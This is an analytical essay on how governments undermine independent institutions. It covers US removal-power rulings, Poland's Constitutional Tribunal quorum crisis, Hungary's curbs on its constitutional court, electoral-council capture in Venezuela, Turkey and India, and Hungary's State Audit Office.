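Openly dismissing members is quick, but it can't be mistaken for routine reform. When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, its government could cite pensions and opportunities for young lawyers, and the EU court considered in its judgment whether those were good reasons.

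### For-cause protection in the United States

The United States has long relied on for-cause protection, which lets the president remove an official only for reasons stated in law. The standard example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

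President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of these reasons, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, the court had held that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. It made an exception for the FTC because it thought the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's.

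Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, have weaker protection. A president may dismiss them for almost any reason but must first notify Congress and explain why. This requirement can embarrass a president who has no good explanation, but it can't prevent the dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice or explanation. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

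In March 2025 Trump also fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court reinstated Slaughter, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended that order and then, on 29 June 2026, ruled 6–3 that the FTC's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, overruling what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

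In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts defends presidential removal power on grounds of accountability. He reasons that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. Voters have no good way to hold anyone responsible, he argues, if the president cannot remove officials who can make binding rules, sue companies and collect billions of dollars in penalties. He adds that independent agencies do not escape politics, because they often end up answering to Congress, and that if Congress could protect any official whenever that seemed reasonable, it could put most of the government beyond the president's control.

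Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from a group that argued for this result, cites the case of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco for four years over an alleged product hazard and lost before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency. The commission then vacated the judge's ruling, so that other companies could not rely on it, and dropped the case. The grievance is real, but it supports the argument for presidential removal power less well than it seems to, because Leachco won only when a judge inside the agency was willing to rule against the commission. The *Slaughter* decision may weaken the job protection of such judges too.

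Justice Sonia Sotomayor argues in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removing officials, that its framers did not debate the subject at their convention, and that early American lawyers disagreed about it. Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. The president now controls those powers, although Congress gave them to the agencies on the condition that they be independent. Congress could take the powers back, but Gorsuch expects it would need enough votes to override a veto.

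Roberts's argument is more persuasive for ordinary regulation, where a new president should be able to change policy, than for bodies that may have to investigate the president's friends or rivals. The decision treats both alike. Its test is whether an agency exercises executive power, and in the court's view an agency does so when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

### What the ruling leaves of independent agencies

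The court ruled only on the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove at will the members of dozens of similar commissions, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The court left open the status of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and of lower-ranking officials. A body that only audits or reports on the government might also fall outside the ruling, because it does not enforce anything against private parties, but no court has yet tested that.

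The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on its board while she fights her dismissal. Roberts wrote that allowing her removal in the meantime would turn for-cause protection "into little more than at-will employment" (quoted by Ballotpedia). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the decision narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The courts have not yet decided whether Trump had good cause. Cook's position resembles that of the Polish judges, because an interim order is keeping her in office until they do. Slaughter lost that protection when the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement.

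Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority for its decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may slow an agency or stop it from acting. They could also give a president who can dismiss members at will a way to shut a commission down. If the commission needs three of its five members to act, the president can dismiss three and nominate nobody.

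## Blocking a court's work and cutting its powers

In December 2015 Poland's new governing majority obstructed the Constitutional Tribunal, the country's constitutional court, without dismissing any judges. It raised the number of judges required for a quorum at a time when the president was refusing to swear in three of them.

### Ten judges for five seats

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for single nine-year terms. Five terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and the others on 2 and 8 December. In June the outgoing majority, led by Civic Platform, passed a law that let it fill all five seats. On 8 October, at its last session before the election, the Sejm elected five judges. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the opposition Law and Justice party, did not swear in any of them.

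Law and Justice won the election, and the new Sejm first met on 12 November. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recounts what followed almost day by day in its *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016). Law and Justice had challenged the June law before the Tribunal in October but withdrew its complaint after winning. A week later, Civic Platform deputies filed the same complaint against the law their own side had passed, presumably because they expected a ruling to save at least three of their judges.

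On 25 November the new Sejm declared that the October elections of judges had no legal effect. The Tribunal asked it not to elect anyone else until the Tribunal had ruled. The Sejm elected five judges of its own on 2 December anyway, and Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, hours before the ruling.

The Tribunal held on 3 December that only the parliament in office when a seat becomes vacant may fill it, because otherwise a parliament could fill seats years ahead. It therefore upheld the election of three of the October judges but not the other two. It also held that the president must swear in judges without delay, because the constitution lets only the Sejm choose them and a president who could refuse would share in that choice. Duda's office replied that he had already sworn in five judges and could not swear in any more, according to the European Court of Human Rights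 in *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021).

| Seats | Judges elected in October | Judges elected in December |
|---|---|---|
| Three, vacant from 6 November | Valid, but never sworn in | Sworn in, but the seats were already filled |
| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December | Elected too early | Valid, and sitting from January 2016 |

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave cases to the two valid December judges but not to the other three. That left 12 working judges.

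### A quorum the Tribunal could not reach

On 22 December the Sejm rewrote the Tribunal's procedure, and the new rules took effect on 28 December, the day they were published. Cases brought by state bodies or groups of MPs now needed at least 13 judges, up from nine, and a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority.

A court with *n* seats and a quorum of *q* can't sit once *n* − *q* + 1 judges are missing. On a court of 15, that takes seven absences if the quorum is nine, but only three if it is 13. Judges count as missing whether they are ill, boycotting the hearing or waiting to be sworn in. The refused oaths had already left three seats out of use, so the Tribunal could not hear these cases even if all 12 working judges turned up.

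| Rules in force | Quorum | Absences that stop the court | Votes to strike down a law, with all 15 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2015 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| From December 2015 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| From August 2016 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Rzepliński could have met the quorum by seating the three disputed judges. But judges chosen by the new majority would have held five of the 15 seats, and any three of them could have stopped a hearing by staying away. If they all attended, the ten other judges would all have had to agree to strike down a law without their votes. In April 2016 the Sejm filled another vacancy with a new candidate rather than one of the October judges. If the disputed three had been seated, there would then have been only nine other judges, one too few to strike down a law without the votes of the new majority's judges.

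Under the voting rule, opposition MPs challenging a law needed at least nine votes. Complaints from individuals went to panels of seven, which decided by simple majority, so a citizen could defeat the same law with four.

Quorums exist to stop a handful of judges from deciding for the whole court. The Venice Commission found that European constitutional courts most often require two thirds of their judges to attend, and that 13 out of 15 was unusually high. Austria, whose constitutional court became unable to act in the 1930s, now has six substitutes for its 12 judges. A quorum could also be set as a share of the judges in office, so that refusing to swear in a judge would also lower the number needed. But a government could then empty most of the seats and leave a few friendly judges to decide everything.

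The December rules slowed the Tribunal down as well. It had to schedule hearings in the order cases arrived, with no exceptions, and wait six months after notifying the parties before a full-bench hearing. Cases that ended in a judgment were already taking 21 months on average, so a new law could be in force for a long time before the judges reached it. If the Tribunal referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, as it had in July 2015, a strict reading of the ordering rule would have held up every later case until the answer came.

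The government said the rule would protect citizens from delay and pointed to a similar rule in Luxembourg. But Luxembourg's court may take urgent cases first. The Venice Commission also found no structural backlog in Poland, where only four cases from 2012 and 2013 were still pending.

### Ruling on the law that stopped it from ruling

The new rules prevented the Tribunal from sitting, even to review the rules themselves. On 9 March 2016 its 12 judges heard the case without applying the disputed provisions and declared the whole December law unconstitutional. They reasoned that the same provisions could not be both the basis for a ruling and its subject. They also interpreted a "full bench" as all the judges who were able to hear the case.

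The two valid December judges had objected when the Tribunal chose this approach in January, arguing that the law was in force and the Tribunal had to follow it. Their objection was serious, since Poland's constitution leaves the Tribunal's procedure to ordinary statute, and a court that chooses which procedural laws to obey is hard for anyone else to control. The Venice Commission sided with the majority. It argued that if the Tribunal had to obey any procedural law until it could review that law, parliament could abolish constitutional review with a one-sentence statute that took effect immediately. The Commission's argument seems stronger. The two-thirds voting rule also seemed to conflict with the constitution, which says that the Tribunal decides by "a majority of votes." Polish constitutional lawyers had generally read this as a simple majority.

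### Unpublished judgments

The constitution requires the government to publish the Tribunal's judgments immediately in the official journal. The prime minister refused to publish the March judgment. Officials later told the Venice Commission that they checked only whether the Tribunal had followed procedure, and that this judgment lacked the required 13 signatures. They could not say what law gave them the power to check. The Tribunal learned of the refusal from the media, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016).

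The Tribunal issued 21 more judgments by August, and the government did not publish those either. But the judges of the Supreme Court resolved in April that unpublished judgments were binding, and the Supreme Administrative Court applied one in August. Several local governments also said they would follow the unpublished judgments. Still, a person who won a case at the Tribunal could not be sure that an official would act on the judgment.

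Constitution-writers can remove this weakness fairly easily. In Germany and Austria, a constitutional ruling binds the parties even if it is not published. In Belgium, a ruling that annuls a law has legal authority only once published, but the court controls publication.

In July 2016 parliament replaced the December rules. The new law lowered the quorum to 11 and restored the simple majority, but it created other ways to delay a case. Any three judges could send a case to the full bench, where the hearing could not go ahead without the prosecutor general or a deputy, a requirement dating from 1997. The justice minister had also been prosecutor general since March. By July the new majority had elected three of the 12 working judges, so those three and the minister could together have blocked any case. Four judges who disagreed with the likely result could also postpone a full-bench decision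 for up to six months.

The Tribunal struck down these provisions on 11 August, five days before the law took effect, and the prime minister refused to publish that judgment as well. On 16 August the government published the 21 other judgments, under a clause that described them as unlawful. It withheld the two judgments about the Tribunal itself until June 2018, when it published them with a note that the Tribunal had broken its own statute and that the laws in question no longer applied.

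### How a new court president ended the contest

None of this put the three disputed judges on the bench, because Rzepliński decided who received cases and kept refusing to give them any. To prepare for the end of his term on 19 December 2016, parliament created the post of acting president of the court and required whoever held it to assign cases to every judge who had taken the oath before Poland's president.

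On 20 December Duda gave the post to Julia Przyłębska, one of the two valid December judges, and she admitted the three disputed judges the same day. The judges then had to nominate candidates for the permanent presidency, at a meeting held on the day it was called and with one judge absent. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for the absent judge, but Duda appointed Przyłębska anyway.

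The Tribunal held out for a year largely because its president controlled the allocation of cases, which also meant the government could time its defeat to the end of the president's term. A rule that let the judges decide together who may sit, or that kept the old president in office until a majority had backed a successor, would at least have forced the government to win over some of the judges. In October 2017 a panel that included two of the three disputed judges voted four to one to uphold the law that had put them on the bench.

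### The government's case

Law and Justice said it was correcting its predecessor's abuse. If all five October judges had taken office, the outgoing majority would have chosen 14 of the Tribunal's 15 members. The government also cited a precedent from 1997, when an outgoing parliament had left three seats for its successor to fill.

The abuse was real, and the Venice Commission traced the crisis to it, though it criticised both majorities for acting unconstitutionally. But the Tribunal had already ruled on 3 December that the new parliament should fill the two December seats, so it is hard to see what the quorum law, passed three weeks later, was meant to correct. The precedent was also weak, because a single decision in 1997 does not establish a custom.

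The Venice Commission's reply on political balance is less convincing. It said that judges have a "duty of ingratitude" towards whoever appointed them and do not represent parties. Judges should behave that way, but some, like István Balsai in Hungary, almost always side with the party that elected them. The commission itself recommended that Poland eventually require a larger majority to elect constitutional judges, or divide the appointments among the president, parliament and the judiciary. Either reform would make it harder for one party to choose 14 of the 15 judges.

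### Two European rulings on the disputed judges

The European Court of Human Rights considered the disputed appointments in a case brought by Xero Flor, a Polish turf grower. The company had sought full compensation for damage by wild boar and deer, arguing that a ministerial regulation could not limit its property rights. When the ordinary courts disagreed, it complained to the Constitutional Tribunal. A panel of five that included one of the disputed judges discontinued the case in July 2017 by three votes to two.

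In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland had violated a company's right to a "tribunal established by law" because of grave irregularities in the election of a judge on the panel that heard its case. The same reasoning applies to other panels that included one of the disputed judges.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 18 December 2025 in case C-448/23, which the European Commission had brought over two 2021 rulings in which the Tribunal rejected parts of EU law. The Commission also challenged the appointments to the Tribunal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025), the Court found serious irregularities in the appointment of the three judges and of the Tribunal's president, and concluded that the Tribunal as a whole was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

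The judgment came ten years after the disputed elections. Przyłębska's nine-year term as a judge, counted from December 2015, had ended a year earlier. Poland must comply and could face fines if it doesn't, but the EU court cannot remove a Polish judge or swear one in. An interim order like the one that restored Poland's Supreme Court judges in 2018 would have been much harder to get in 2015, when EU case law on judicial independence was less developed. Poland had another dispute over refused oaths in 2026.

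### How Hungary cut the court's powers

Poland's government did not have the votes to amend the constitution, so the Constitutional Tribunal could review any law the government passed about it. The government could keep those laws in force only by ignoring the Tribunal's rulings. In Hungary, Fidesz held two thirds of the seats in parliament, so it could amend the constitution to change what the Constitutional Court was allowed to review.

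It began with tax. In 2010 parliament introduced a retroactive tax on payments to former senior officials, and the court struck it down that October. Within weeks parliament amended the constitution to allow such taxes expressly and restricted the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. The court could still check whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. But it could strike down the content of these laws only if they violated one of four groups of rights:

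- life and human dignity
- the protection of personal data
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion
- rights connected with citizenship.

Property and equal treatment are not on the list, although a person challenging a tax would probably rely on them. The new constitution kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of annual economic output. The restriction had no end date, and the size of the debt has no bearing on whether a tax is discriminatory, so the debt condition only made it look like an emergency measure. The judges got around the restriction once, in May 2011, when they struck down the retroactive tax again, this time for violating human dignity.

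Parliament also began writing provisions the court had rejected into the constitution. In November 2012 the court ruled that punishing people for living in public places when they had no alternative violated human dignity. On 11 March 2013 parliament adopted the Fourth Amendment, which allowed laws and local rules against living in specified public areas. The government replied that this clause only permitted such rules and did not itself make homelessness a crime. In its *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), the Venice Commission described a systematic pattern of using amendments to shield ordinary laws from review.

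The same amendment barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, a power the judges had suggested in December 2012 that they might have. The government said the amendment widened the court's role because it expressly allowed the court to check how amendments were adopted. Hungary had a reasonable case on the general principle, since France and Belgium also reject judicial review of the content of amendments, and the Venice Commission accepted that no European standard requires it. But without such review, a governing bloc that can amend the constitution alone can protect almost any law by writing it into the constitution. The government pointed out that Austria's parliament had also overridden its constitutional court this way. Austria's court, however, had warned in 1988 that doing so repeatedly might amount to a total revision of the constitution, and it annulled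 a constitutional provision in 2001.

The Fourth Amendment also repealed every Constitutional Court ruling from before January 2012 but preserved their legal effects, so the death penalty, which the court had abolished in 1990, did not return. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), a critical paper written that month, argued that the clause practically banned the court from referring to its earlier case law. That claim was too strong, because the court was citing old rulings again by June.

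The court's judges had never been strictly bound by their own precedents, which weakens the government's argument that the repeal gave them more freedom. Judges in ordinary courts probably lost more, because they had relied on two decades of rulings to interpret constitutional rights.

The amendment came a month before the judges elected under the 2010 rules became a majority. After that, the government had less need to restrict the court. But the restrictions would still apply if the court later had different judges, and a later government could lift them only if it too had two thirds of the seats in parliament.

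## Taking over the body that runs elections

A government that controls the courts can still lose an election, so it has a strong reason to seek control of the body that runs elections. Election commissions do much more than count votes, and each of their powers can help a governing party in a different way.

| Stage | What the commission decides | What a government gains from controlling it |
|---|---|---|
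| Voter roll | Who can register, where and for how long | Fewer votes from groups that favour the opposition |
| Candidates | Who appears on the ballot | Weaker or divided opponents |
| Campaign | Whether to enforce rules on money, media and state resources | An advantage in spending and publicity |
| Voting and count | Where people vote, who may watch and which ballots are valid | Pressure on voters, or a changed result in a close race |
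| Publication | Which figures the public sees, and when | A result that nobody can check |
| Disputes | Whether to act on complaints or order a new vote | A second chance after a defeat |

Interfering before the vote is less risky, because each decision looks administrative and nobody can say exactly how many votes it moved. But it only improves the government's odds. Controlling the count or the published result can reverse any defeat, though thousands of people at polling stations have seen the real numbers. Bisarya and Rogers point out that if a commission is too well protected to take over, a government can move some of the commission's powers to a new body with friendlier members.

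### How Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal came to name the electoral council

Venezuela's constitution makes the National Electoral Council a separate branch of government, with five members who serve seven-year terms. The Venezuelan jurist Brewer-Carías (2015) explains that the National Assembly must elect them by a two-thirds vote, so the government and opposition normally have to agree.

They did not agree in 2014, and on 22 December the Assembly declared a "legislative omission", meaning it had failed to do something the constitution required. Four days later the Supreme Tribunal, which Hugo Chávez had packed ten years earlier, ruled that it would choose the members itself. It swore them in on 29 December. The Carter Center's *Occasional Report on Venezuela’s Political Electoral Context* (2014), from a US organisation that observes elections, notes that the constitution gives this choice to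 the Assembly. Brewer-Carías called the episode a coup d'état.

This remedy defeats the purpose of a two-thirds rule. If a deadlock sends the decision to a court friendly to the governing party, that party does better by refusing to compromise. A fallback that favours neither side, such as drawing lots among qualified candidates, would have given both a reason to bargain.

In December 2015 the opposition won its own two-thirds majority in the Assembly, which the constitution required for appointing council members. The Tribunal's electoral chamber objected to some of the new deputies, and the Tribunal held the Assembly in contempt for seating them. In August 2016 the Assembly set up a committee to start choosing new council members. The Tribunal refused to accept it, as Tribunal Supremo de Justicia's *Sentencia 1086* (2016) recounts, so the opposition could not use its majority to appoint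 them.

The council helped the government that same year. Venezuelans can vote to recall a president in the second half of the term, and in 2016 the opposition began collecting signatures against Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. The council moved slowly, then suspended the signature drive in October after lower courts in several states alleged fraud in an earlier round, and the recall vote never took place. Delay alone was enough to protect the governing party, because if voters recall a president during the last two years of a term, the vice-president serves the rest of it. A successful recall after early January 2017 would therefore have left the same party in office.

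The Tribunal used the omission argument again in June 2020, in a case brought by small parties that wanted to take part in that year's legislative election. The government and the main opposition were still in talks, according to I-CONnect's *The Constitutional Chamber’s Recent Decisions to Enable Legislative Elections in Autocratic Venezuela*. This time the Tribunal made one of its own judges, Indira Alfonzo, president of the council, as Diario de Los Andes' *Los nuevos rectores del CNE designados por el TSJ* reported. Tania D'Amelio, a former council member, has moved in the other direction and now heads the Tribunal's constitutional chamber, according to Runrun.es' *Mayoría de magistrados oficialistas aspira a seguir en el TSJ* (2026).

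By 2023 the government had its own majority in the Assembly and no longer needed the Tribunal to appoint the electoral council. The sitting council resigned with five years left in its term. Two members linked to the opposition did not support the resignation at first but had to leave as well. The new council's president had disqualified opposition candidates as comptroller general.

### The election of 28 July 2024

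The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes an electoral council that helped Maduro at almost every stage before the vote. The council opened 315 fixed registration centres, down from 531 before the previous presidential election, and civic groups estimated that up to three million eligible people inside the country were not on the roll. About 5.5 million Venezuelans of voting age lived abroad, but only about 69,000 were registered there, because consulates demanded documents, such as residence visas, that many migrants did not have.

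María Corina Machado had won the opposition's primary with more than 90 per cent of the vote, but the government had banned her from office. Her replacement, Corina Yoris, could not register before the deadline because the council's computer system did not accept her registration. The council gave no reason. It eventually accepted the opposition's third choice, a former diplomat named Edmundo González.

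The council also opened 1,762 new voting centres, nearly a tenth of them in government welfare offices, and said they would make voting more accessible. For the first time, it required party observers to be registered to vote at the polling station they observed, which made it harder for the opposition to find observers in ruling-party strongholds.

The voting machines themselves were good, and both the government and the opposition trusted their software. Ten academics chosen by the two sides had examined it line by line in 2021 and checked the changes in 2024. Each machine gave voters a paper receipt to put in a ballot box. After voting ended, it printed a tally sheet with each candidate's total, a QR code and a digital signature, then sent the results to the council in Caracas. Party observers were entitled to a copy of the sheet.

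On election night this transmission worked well at first and then stopped abruptly, according to the *Interim Report* (2024) of the UN Panel of Experts, four specialists whom the council had invited. Shortly after midnight the council's president blamed a cyberattack for the delay and declared Maduro the winner by 51.2 per cent to 44.2, with 80 per cent of results received. Only three officials had access to the national totals that night, so a government that wanted to control the announcement did not need the council's wider staff to cooperate.

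The announced figures were 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the other candidates, or 10,058,774 in all. If you take 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 per cent of that total and round to whole votes, you get exactly those three numbers. The odds of this happening by chance in a real count are roughly one in 100 million. An official may have worked backwards from rounded percentages through carelessness rather than fraud, but the announced numbers would still not be an actual count.

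The council never published results by polling station. It later said the attack had hit its web server, but it could have given the parties the data on a flash drive. It also cancelled three audits due in the following days. One would have looked for interference with the transmission, and another would have compared the results stored in a sample of machines with the council's totals, the tally sheets and the paper receipts.

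The UN experts wrote that announcing an outcome without details or tabulated results "has no precedent in contemporary democratic elections". But the Carter Center notes that the council had already withheld detailed results in the 2017 vote for a constituent assembly and in a 2023 referendum on a territorial dispute with Guyana.

### What the tally sheets showed

ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes how the opposition had prepared for this by training 90,000 party representatives to stay in the polling stations until they had a copy of the tally sheet. They scanned the QR codes on the sheets with a custom-made app, which gave the campaign the results immediately. Volunteers then carried the paper sheets to scanners by car, motorcycle, bicycle and boat. The campaign put the scans on a website where voters could enter their identity number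 and see the sheet from the machine they had used.

| | Electoral council, 2 August | Published tally sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of polling stations | About 97% | 81.7% |
| Votes for González | 5,326,104 | 7,156,462 |
| Votes for Maduro | 6,408,844 | 3,241,461 |
| Polling stations with published results | None | 24,532 |

The two columns cannot both be right, because González has far more votes in the right-hand one even though it covers fewer polling stations. According to the sheets, he won 67 per cent of the vote and Maduro won 30 per cent.

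The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. González led by 3,915,001 votes, and the polling stations without sheets had 3,576,544 registered voters. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won just over half of all votes. This calculation leaves out about 69,000 voters abroad, but they were too few to close the gap.

That argument depends on the sheets being genuine. Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, decoded the QR codes for the Associated Press and got similar totals from 79 per cent of the machines, but they could not verify that the sheets were authentic. The UN panel found all the security features of the originals in a small sample and thought these features very hard to fake, but it did not check the vote totals. The Carter Center examined several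 of the paper originals, which had the right security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the opposition's data with the photographed sheets for 100 randomly chosen polling stations and found no discrepancies. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports that videos from election night, many of them showing officials reading out results, matched the published sheets apart from small differences, often due to human error.

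The government said that the opposition had forged the sheets and that some lacked signatures. The sheets did come from one side, and soldiers and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition representatives out of the polling stations, which could explain missing signatures. But the ruling party's representatives had their own copies and the army was guarding the originals, so publishing either set would have exposed a forgery. *Debunking Chavista Allegations Against the Opposition’s Proof of Electoral Victory* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) points out that the ruling party had published its own sheets after the 2013 election. This time, neither it nor the council produced any.

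Instead, Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to verify the result, although the constitution gives that job to the council. The Tribunal confirmed his victory on 22 August after a review without opposition or independent observers. The Carter Center concluded that the tally sheets showed a clear victory for González and that the election could not be considered democratic. The UN experts, who had no mandate to judge who won, said the council's handling of results fell short of the basic transparency a credible election needs.

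### Turkey and India

Turkey's Supreme Election Council consists of senior judges, and nobody can appeal against its decisions. In 2017, the president's side narrowly won a referendum on giving him much wider powers. On voting day, the council had decided to accept ballots without the official stamp, although the election law treated them as invalid. It argued that voters should not lose their votes because of officials' mistakes. That principle is reasonable, but the stamp is meant to show that a ballot is genuine, and the council dropped this safeguard too late to replace it.

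In 2019 the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu narrowly won Istanbul's mayoral election, and the board annulled the result because some polling officials were not the civil servants the law required. It let the votes for district mayors and councils stand, even though the same officials had handled them and voters had put them in the same envelopes. İmamoğlu won the repeat election by a much larger margin.

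India's dispute is about who appoints the election commissioners. For decades the government alone chose them. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose them until parliament passed a law on appointments. Parliament passed one later that year, which replaced the chief justice on the panel with a minister picked by the prime minister.

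The government argues that the constitution leaves these appointments to parliament, that the court had described its own arrangement as temporary, and that a commission can be independent without a judge on the panel that selects it. It can also point out that the opposition leader now has a seat on the panel, which was not the case before 2023. These points are fair, but the prime minister and his minister can always outvote the opposition leader by two to one, so the opposition can object to a candidate but cannot block one. The law makes capture easier, but that does not mean capture has happened, since commissioners may still act independently once appointed.

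### Hungary and Poland: captured or only tilted?

Many scholars have described elections under Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland as "competitive but unfair", a phrase associated with the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. In *Choice Illusions*, Szwed (2025) thinks this description is too mild and has led researchers to take both parties' majorities for granted. He argues that the two governments laid the foundations for gaming elections, if not capturing them outright.

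Much of Szwed's evidence concerns the period before voting. By mid-2017 about 90 per cent of Hungarian media outlets were in pro-Fidesz hands. Officials in some Hungarian villages used their control over public-works jobs to secure votes. In Poland the state energy company Orlen bought a publisher with some 20 regional dailies, and it cut fuel prices before the 2023 election. Both governments also held referendums alongside parliamentary elections, which let them pay for campaign messages with public money. He accepts that the two parties were popular and campaigned well, and that voting was peaceful and fairly well organised.

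Law and Justice came first in 2023 but could not form a government, and Fidesz lost heavily to Tisza in 2026. If capture means being able to decide the result, neither party had achieved it, so "tilted" seems the better word. But these losses don't show that the earlier elections were fair. The opposition can win a tilted election, but only when the government has become very unpopular. Suppose a government's advantages add five percentage points to its vote. A challenger who would have won a fair two-party race with 52 per cent then loses with 47, while one who would have won with 56 still wins with 51.

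The Hungarian result also shows the risk of writing election rules on the assumption that the ruling party will always win. Fidesz had introduced "winner compensation" for parties that win districts, which presumably helped Tisza win its own two-thirds majority.

### Copies that the commission does not control

Hungarian and Polish voters could remove their governments because the official count still reflected their votes. Venezuela's official count did not, and the tally sheets were not enough to put the president voters had chosen in office. González fled to Spain in September 2024, and Maduro began a new term the following January. In August 2026 activists were still demanding a new electoral council, according to Confirmado's *Activistas protestan en la AN para exigir a la mesa de diálogo* (2026).

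But because of the sheets, the council was not the only source of information about the vote. Even the presidents of Brazil and Colombia, both allies of Maduro, urged him to publish the official sheets. The evidence was also hard to destroy. On 2 August masked men ransacked the opposition's headquarters and took documents and equipment, but the campaign published its scans the same day.

This worked because the law gave rival parties a copy at the polling station, where the council's leaders could not change it, and because the codes made forgery difficult. An independent copy is much less useful if the official body makes it later or can take it back. Copies also protect only the count. They don't help people who could not register to vote or candidates whom the council kept off the ballot.

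The proof was strong partly because González won by a wide margin. If his lead had been a few hundred thousand votes, the 18 per cent of tally sheets the opposition did not obtain could have left the winner in doubt.

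## Turning auditors and prosecutors away from the government

An auditor or prosecutor can ignore a case without announcing anything, whereas an election commission has to announce a result, which voters can compare with what they saw at the polls.

Staff at audit offices choose which ministries, agencies and state companies to inspect, ask for the records, and compare the spending with the law and the budget. They publish what they find, usually in a report to parliament, and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge anyone. Most audit offices can't cancel a contract or punish a minister themselves. A government can therefore neutralise an audit office either by getting the auditors to stop looking or by making sure that nobody acts on their findings. The US inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in 2025 also depended on others to act on what they found.

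Even a published report may not constrain anyone. In May 2025 the State Audit Office of Hungary (2025) told parliament that the government's 2026 budget was "substantiated by calculations" and that the government could raise the planned revenue if the economy grew as forecast, though critics of a budget often dispute such forecasts. The office's president also approved the next government's budget a year and a half later, so a favourable opinion isn't by itself a sign of party loyalty.

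### Why this kind of capture is hard to see

Capture is harder to detect in an audit office than in a court. A court has to answer the cases people bring and usually gives reasons, so lawyers can compare its rulings before and after new judges arrive. The head of an audit office can steer inspectors away from a few sensitive places while the office keeps its staff, its budget and its usual number of reports, and the audits that don't happen leave no reports to examine. Bisarya and Rogers add that watchdogs already attract less public attention than parliament or the courts.

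Auditors are supposed to inspect the public bodies where they see the most risk, so if they avoid those that award contracts to the prime minister's friends, the head of the office can always say that something else was more urgent. Outsiders may not know which bodies to watch either. Avoidance would be easier to detect if auditors chose at random. Suppose they inspected 200 of a country's 2,000 public bodies each year, and 20 of the 2,000 awarded such contracts. They would miss all 20 by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so one year without inspecting any of them would prove little, but they would miss all 20 three years running only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

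In 2026, Hungary's new governing party, Tisza, called on the chief prosecutor, the head of the audit office and others to resign, citing decisions they had "made, or omitted to make", Daily News Hungary reported. Individual omissions are very hard to prove. Comparing how a watchdog treats similar conduct by different parties is easier.

### Hungary's State Audit Office

László Domokos ran the State Audit Office from 2010 to 2022. He was deputy leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group from 1998 to 2002 and a Fidesz MP until he took the job, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Opposition sees ÁSZ fines as politically motivated*.

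The office also audits political parties. In spring 2017 Jobbik, then the strongest opposition party, ran an anti-government poster campaign on billboards belonging to Lajos Simicska, a tycoon who had fallen out with Orbán two years earlier. The auditors decided that Simicska had charged far less than the market price and treated the discount as an illegal donation. Fox News' *Hungary’s Jobbik party says state fine risks election run* reports that the party faced a fine equal to the discount and could lose the same amount again from its state funding. Jobbik received a second penalty in February 2019 for spending in the 2018 campaign.

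| Penalty on Jobbik | Million forints |
|---|---|
| Fine for the 2017 billboards | 331.7 |
| Matching loss of state funding | 331.7 |
| Penalty for 2018 campaign spending | 273 |
| Total | About 936 |

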